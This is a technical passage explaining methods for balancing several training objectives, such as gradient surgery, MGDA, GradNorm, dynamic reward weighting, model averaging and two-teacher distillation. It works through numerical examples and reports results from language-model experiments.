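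Some fault of this kind is unavoidable. Ecoffet and Lehman cite a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which shows that a voting system without randomness must sometimes pick an option when every voter prefers another, sometimes change its choice because of an irrelevant extra option, or let one voter decide everything. They recommend choosing the method whose fault would do the least harm. Normalising reward terms within a group of rollouts, as MO-GRPO does, carries a similar risk, because one rollout with an extreme score on a term increases that term's spread and weakens the term's influence on how training ranks the other rollouts.

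## Can adjusting the gradients or training separate models avoid the choice?

All the rules so far combine the scores and then compute one update to the model. A designer can also compute a separate update for each objective and reconcile the updates, or train separate models and merge them. Many of these methods come from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks, such as translating English into both French and Chinese.

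### Updates that pull in different directions

Suppose a network has only two adjustable numbers. An objective's gradient points in the direction that raises it fastest, and a longer gradient means a steeper rise. Let the gradient be (6, 0) for brevity and (−1, 1) for accuracy. A small step changes each objective by roughly the dot product of the step and that objective's gradient. The dot product of the two gradients is −6, so a small step along either gradient makes the other objective worse. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls such gradients conflicting.

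With equal weights, training follows the sum of the gradients, (5, 1). This sum has a dot product of 30 with brevity's gradient and −4 with accuracy's, so brevity rises fast and accuracy falls. This happens because brevity's gradient is more than four times as long as accuracy's and largely sets the direction of the sum.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that conflict between gradients is not a problem in itself. The total still rises by 26, as the designer wanted. The two gradients point in exactly opposite directions even when the cleaning robot has found its best split between floors and windows. Yu's group expects harm when conflicting gradients also differ greatly in length and the curvature is high, which means that the gradients change quickly along the step. The dominant objective then gains less than its gradient predicts, and the other loses more.

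### Three ways to change the update

The Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm, or MGDA, considers every mixture αg₁ + (1 − α)g₂ of the two gradients, with α between 0 and 1, and follows the shortest one. Setting the derivative of the squared length to zero gives

α = (|g₂|² − g₁·g₂) / |g₁ − g₂|² = (2 + 6) / 50 = 0.16

The update is 0.16 × (6, 0) + 0.84 × (−1, 1) = (0.12, 0.84). Its dot product with each gradient is 0.72, so both objectives improve by the same amount.

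PCGrad, the method that Yu's group proposes, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. It replaces g₁ with

g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²)g₂ = (6, 0) + 3 × (−1, 1) = (3, 3)

and, in the same way, g₂ with (0, 1). The sum is (3, 4), which raises brevity by 18 and accuracy by 1. If the original gradients do not conflict, PCGrad leaves them alone. With more than two objectives, it repeats the projection for each conflicting pair in random order.

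GradNorm, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, gradually adjusts the weights to bring the weighted gradients to target lengths. The targets are equal if all objectives have made the same relative progress, and longer for any objectives that have fallen behind. For equal lengths, accuracy needs 4.2 times the weight of brevity. With weights that add up to 2, the update is then (0.67, 1.62).

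| Method | Weight on accuracy if brevity has 1 | Update | Change in brevity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | (5, 1) | +30 | −4 |
| PCGrad | 3.4 | (3, 4) | +18 | +1 |
| GradNorm | 4.2 | (0.67, 1.62) | +4.0 | +0.95 |
| MGDA | 5.25 | (0.12, 0.84) | +0.72 | +0.72 |

Each update is a weighted sum of the original gradients. At this point in training, any weight on accuracy between 3 and 6 would improve both objectives, so a fixed weight of 4 would have done as well. Unlike fixed weighting, the methods recalculate the weights at every step. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proves that PCGrad always amounts to such a reweighting, which is partly random when there are more than two tasks.

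Each method also sets a trade-off between brevity and accuracy that nobody chose deliberately. In the last two columns, brevity gains 18 times as much as accuracy under PCGrad, about four times as much under GradNorm and the same amount under MGDA. These ratios come from the lengths of the gradients, which depend on the units of the rewards. If the designer multiplied the brevity reward by 10, MGDA would still equalise the two changes in the new units, so brevity would gain only a tenth as much as accuracy in the original units.

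*MGDA-Decoupled* (2026), a paper on language models, describes this as a tendency to favour objectives with small gradients. Scaling all gradients to the same length beforehand removes the tendency, but it treats an objective that has nearly stopped improving the same as one that has barely started. The paper's method scales the gradients by their losses to find the mixture, then applies that mixture to the unscaled gradients.

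### Where these methods stop

MGDA offers the clearest guarantee. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) explains that following a non-zero result improves every objective if the step is small enough. When the result is zero, the model is at a Pareto stationary point, where no small step can improve all objectives at once.

That guarantee doesn't determine which compromise the model reaches. Suppose the cleaning robot can adjust only the share of its hour that it spends on floors. Raising that share always helps the floors and harms the windows, so the two gradients point in opposite directions and their shortest mixture is zero. A robot that starts with 95% of its time on floors therefore stays at 95%. PCGrad stops there too, because its projection removes both gradients. If each reward grew with the square root of the time spent, an equally weighted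 sum would have moved the robot to an even split.

Yu and colleagues prove that for two convex losses, PCGrad with small enough steps reaches either the minimum of their sum or a point where their gradients directly oppose each other. They consider the second outcome unlikely in practice, because training estimates gradients from small batches, and these noisy estimates rarely oppose each other exactly. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) objects that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step. It also reports that PCGrad works well only when the order of the projections is random, which suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right.

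GradNorm can make an objective worse even when there are only two objectives. Suppose brevity's loss has fallen to 20% of its starting value and accuracy's to 60%. GradNorm has a setting that controls how strongly it helps objectives that have fallen behind. When this is set to 1, accuracy's weighted gradient becomes three times as long as brevity's, and in the example brevity would get worse.

CAGrad, proposed in the 2021 paper, searches near the average gradient for the update that most improves the worst-off objective. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) applies it to language models and replaces the plain average with a weighted one. The weights determine which compromise the method should stay close to, but the user still has to choose them.

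### Comparisons with a tuned weighted sum

Yu's group reported that PCGrad raised the success rate in multi-task reinforcement learning by more than 30 percentage points. Kurin and colleagues compared several such methods with the plain sum on image tasks and simulated robot-arm tasks. They gave the plain sum the same standard aids as the other methods, such as penalties on large parameters and, for the robot tasks, a better way of normalising rewards. No method consistently beat the plain sum. On a set of 50 robot tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. A run on those tasks took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA.

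Kurin's group suggests, as a partial explanation, that the special methods helped in earlier work by preventing overfitting, in which a network learns its training examples too closely. MGDA and PCGrad can stop at points where the summed objective could still improve, and stopping early is a known remedy for overfitting.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained translation models with weighted sums that gave French between 10% and 90% of the weight, and plotted the resulting trade-off curve. For French and Chinese, the results from MGDA, PCGrad and GradNorm all fell on that curve. In most runs, the weights these methods calculated barely changed, so the methods behaved much like fixed weights. For French and Romanian, which had few Romanian training examples, a weighted sum with weights near 0.3 and 0.7 did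 better in both languages on new text than any of the specialised methods.

The ranking of the methods also depended on how much each language counted towards the final score. MGDA looked best if French counted for 90%, while PCGrad and GradNorm looked better if the languages counted equally. Computing separate gradients slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. When Xin and colleagues used that computing time for a deeper network instead, the whole trade-off curve improved.

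They warn that poor tuning can make a new method seem clearly better than a weighted sum when it merely had a more suitable learning rate. Results varied six to seven times as much across only three widely spaced learning rates as they did across random seeds.

### What a weighted sum can still miss

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, answered with a mathematical analysis of linear networks, which contain no nonlinear functions. If the layer that the tasks share is wide enough, the network can do its best on every task at once, and training with any positive weights will find that solution. If the layer is too narrow, improving one task can harm another, and the attainable results form several surfaces that meet in valleys. A balanced solution in such a valley can be Pareto-optimal even though no set of weights makes it the best choice.

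One experiment compared the weighted sum with two versions of MGDA at predicting the forces at three joints of a robot arm, using a model with a shared layer of width one. Across 100,000 random weight settings, the weighted sum found solutions near the corners and along some edges of the Pareto front, which predicted the force well at one or two of the joints. Both versions of MGDA found balanced solutions in the middle of the front.

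Hu and colleagues' proofs cover only linear networks whose shared layers are very narrow or one unit too narrow, while Xin's group trained large nonlinear networks. Hu and colleagues do not dispute those experiments or recommend MGDA in particular. They also show that choosing at random between two trained networks fills in the valleys, as a coin toss between racing and creeping fills in the dent for the delivery robot.

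### Language models with several rewards

Results from translation may not carry over to brevity and accuracy, because French and Chinese are separate tasks, while brevity and accuracy are scores for the same answer. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) tested nine methods on language models, including an equally weighted sum, MGDA and GradNorm, as well as their own method, COVER. Their main experiment trained three small models on mathematics problems, with pass-or-fail rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. They counted it as interference when one objective's score fell well below its peak while another's improved.

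This happened in 19 of 30 runs, and accuracy was the objective that fell every time. The model mattered more than the method. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy fell 14 percentage points from its peak with the weighted sum and 42 with MGDA, the worst result of all. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B, it fell 20 points with the weighted sum, while MGDA, GradNorm and two other gradient methods improved all three objectives. Interference also appeared when the gradients did not conflict strongly, so removing conflicts could not have prevented all of it.

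Qwen2.5-1.5B reached a final accuracy of 53.5% when trained on accuracy alone, compared with 35.9% when trained on the sum of the three rewards. The conciseness reward probably contributed to the lower accuracy, because an answer passed only if it was shorter than the average of all training answers so far, and this limit fell as the answers got shorter. The model trained on conciseness alone ended with an accuracy of zero.

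Lu and Jiang derive a simpler warning sign than gradient conflict, based on the covariance between an objective's reward and the total score. For a small update, the objective's average reward changes in proportion to this covariance, as in the selection part of the Price equation. COVER raises an objective's weight whenever the covariance is below a target. With the highest target they tried, the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, while the share of answers that passed the conciseness check fell from 95.9% to 85.9%. But the covariance never reached the target, so COVER kept raising the weight on accuracy until it made up 74% of the total weight. In effect, the designer chose a priority by choosing the target. The covariance was positive on nearly all the mathematics problems even though accuracy fell from its peak, so its sign does not explain every decline.

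The mathematics results are weaker evidence for gradient methods than they first seem. The methods can beat an equally weighted sum on one model and do much worse on another. A carefully tuned sum, which Xin's group insisted on as the comparison, is a harder test. The researchers behind the mathematics results did try unequal fixed weights on a separate instruction-following test, and most methods still improved one objective at the expense of another.

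### Dynamic reward weighting

Lu and colleagues proposed two ways to adjust rewards during training in September 2025. The simpler one keeps the designer's weights and tracks the hypervolume of the versions of the model saved so far. After each step, it tests the model on separate problems and multiplies all rewards in the next step by

0.5 + 1.5 tanh(increase in hypervolume)

The factor is 0.5 if the new version adds nothing to the front, and approaches 2 if it adds a lot. Because the factor is the same for every reward term, it doesn't change the balance between them. It also can't change the advantages in the original GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it.

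The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, using three training algorithms and three sets of weights. In four of the nine combinations, the hypervolume factor improved the average on all three objectives. With GRPO and the accuracy-focused weights, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% and length fell from 701 to 619 tokens. If that version of GRPO included the usual division, the gain must have come from chance or some other difference between the runs.

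The second method changes the weights themselves. It computes each objective's influence, the dot product of its gradient with the sum of all the gradients, and multiplies its weight by

exp(η × influence / μ)

where η and μ control how fast the weights move. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. In the example with two adjustable numbers, brevity's influence is 30 and accuracy's is −4. If η/μ is 0.01, equal weights become 0.58 for brevity and 0.42 for accuracy, so this rule strengthens the objective that is already winning. PCGrad, GradNorm and MGDA would all shift weight to accuracy instead.

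The rule can still help a slow objective once an easy one is nearly saturated, because the easy objective's gradient shrinks. In the experiments, the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. With GRPO, the results were as follows:

| Weights | Set-up | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, accuracy-focused | Gradient experiment | 83.6% | 831 | 94.8% |
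| Fixed, balanced | Gradient experiment | 83.0% | 861 | 96.0% |
| Fixed, efficiency-focused | Gradient experiment | 83.5% | 842 | 95.0% |
| Adjusted by gradients | Gradient experiment | 83.6% | 650 | 98.0% |
| Fixed, efficiency-focused | Hypervolume experiment | 83.7% | 650 | 97.0% |

The figures are averages over the best trade-offs among the versions saved during a run. In the gradient experiment, adjusting the weights shortened answers by more than a fifth without reducing accuracy. Yet fixed weights did almost as well in the hypervolume experiment, which used a constant learning rate instead of a falling one. Xin's group had warned about this kind of sensitivity.

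The gradient method also shortened answers with the other two algorithms, and it kept its advantage on a coding task and in three other model families. But on Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, shorter answers consistently came with lower accuracy, and neither method helped much. Lu and Jiang, who had both worked on dynamic reward weighting, later tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, and accuracy fell from a peak of 67% to 51%.

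### One model for every set of weights

A developer can train a policy that takes the weights as an input, rather than finding the right weights before training. Each training episode uses different weights, and the user chooses a set when running the finished model. D³PO, the method by Ambadkar and colleagues, uses a network that predicts future rewards with a separate output for each objective. The learner calculates an advantage for each objective, applies Proximal Policy Optimization's clipping rule to each one separately, and only then combines the results using the user's weights.

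Suppose an action has an advantage of +2 for speed and −1.8 for energy, each with a weight of 0.5. Adding the weighted advantages before clipping gives +0.1. If the action has already become 30% more probable during the update and the clipping limit is 20%, this positive advantage has no further effect. If each objective is clipped separately, the speed term stops raising the probability, but the energy term can still lower it. Until clipping takes effect, both methods give the same update if the advantages are on the same scale.

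On simulated robots, Ambadkar's group found that the objectives' gradients opposed each other in 36% to 53% of training steps, and that adding the advantages early removed 60% to 65% of their combined size. The group also added a term to the training objective that penalises the policy unless its behaviour changes in proportion to the change in the objectives' weights. Without it, the network might learn one safe average behaviour and ignore the weights. The group reports that a single network covered the Pareto front better than collections of up to 200 separate networks, on problems with as many as nine objectives.

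The user still has to choose the weights, and for any given set, the policy is still trained to maximise a weighted sum. But the user can see what each choice does before settling on one, which is easier than predicting it before training. The method also depends on the user being able to choose the weights. A company that offers everyone the same chatbot model must choose them itself.

### Averaging trained models

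*Rewarded Soups*, a 2023 paper by Ramé and colleagues, describes a way to postpone the choice without giving the network an extra input. The developer trains copies of one starting model, each on a single reward, and then averages their parameters. The average might give 70% weight to the copy trained for accuracy and 30% to the copy trained for brevity. The developer can later change the balance by averaging again with different percentages, without retraining.

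Averaging two networks' parameters is different from averaging their behaviour. Suppose a tiny network outputs the product of its two parameters. Versions with parameters (1, 4) and (4, 1) both output 4, but their average, (2.5, 2.5), outputs 6.25. The method therefore relies on the copies staying similar enough for the models in between to work well, which is why they share a starting point. If two rewards require very different behaviour, averaging brings the conflict back. Hu's random choice between two networks avoids this problem, but each answer then comes from one extreme or the other.

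### Beam's two teachers

Reflection trained two experts for Beam, one for reasoning, coding and other long tasks, and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. It then trained a third model, the student, to imitate both. Yu and colleagues noted in 2020 that several reinforcement learning methods had already trained separate models and distilled them into one, but that this lost the efficiency of joint training.

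The student first learned from the fine-tuning examples of both experts, including answers that the experts had written. This did not fully recover their abilities, so Reflection added on-policy distillation, in which the student learns from its own rollouts. For each rollout, the system selects one expert as the teacher and compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token. With p for the student's probabilities and q for the teacher's, training reduces the sum of

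p ln(p / q)

over all tokens in the vocabulary. The sum is zero when the distributions match. No reward enters the calculation, so reward terms no longer compete at this stage, although they did while each expert was in training.

A routing table determines which teacher supervises each rollout. The reasoning expert supervises all mathematics, coding and search tasks, and the alignment expert supervises safety, conversation and questions that test whether the model can identify what it doesn't know. For instruction-following and long-document tasks, each expert has a 50% chance of supervising a rollout. For some tool-use tasks, the split is 60:40 in favour of the reasoning expert.

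On these shared tasks, the routing probabilities act as weights, which someone still has to choose. Suppose the reasoning expert calls a tool immediately 90% of the time, while the alignment expert asks the user a question first 90% of the time. With a 60:40 split, the student minimises its average distance from the teachers by calling the tool 61% of the time. A weighted sum of two rewards, one for each action, would push that figure to 100%. Distillation produces a compromise because each further step away from either teacher adds a larger penalty, much as diminishing returns produce a compromise in the cleaning example.

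The merged model kept most of what the experts could do:

| Test | Reasoning expert | Alignment expert | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, programming | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, programming | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
| AIME 2026, mathematics | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
| AA-LCR, long documents | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| IFBench, following instructions | – | 77.3 | 79.3 |
| AA-Omniscience, factual knowledge | 0.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 |

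A dash means the expert did not supervise that kind of task. The gap between the experts on factual knowledge shows how much a single model might have lost by copying the wrong expert. But routing did not completely separate the behaviours. Only the alignment expert supervised safety tasks, yet merging undid much of that expert's learned shift towards refusal.

Reflection also tested for what it calls split-braining, in which the student behaves like one teacher or the other depending on the kind of prompt it seems to have received. It hid difficult reasoning problems inside ordinary conversations and found no significant loss of reasoning ability. But models sometimes did not adjust to small changes in a prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved as the alignment expert would. A user who asks a technical question and adds a minor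 instruction about style may therefore get a response like the reasoning expert's.
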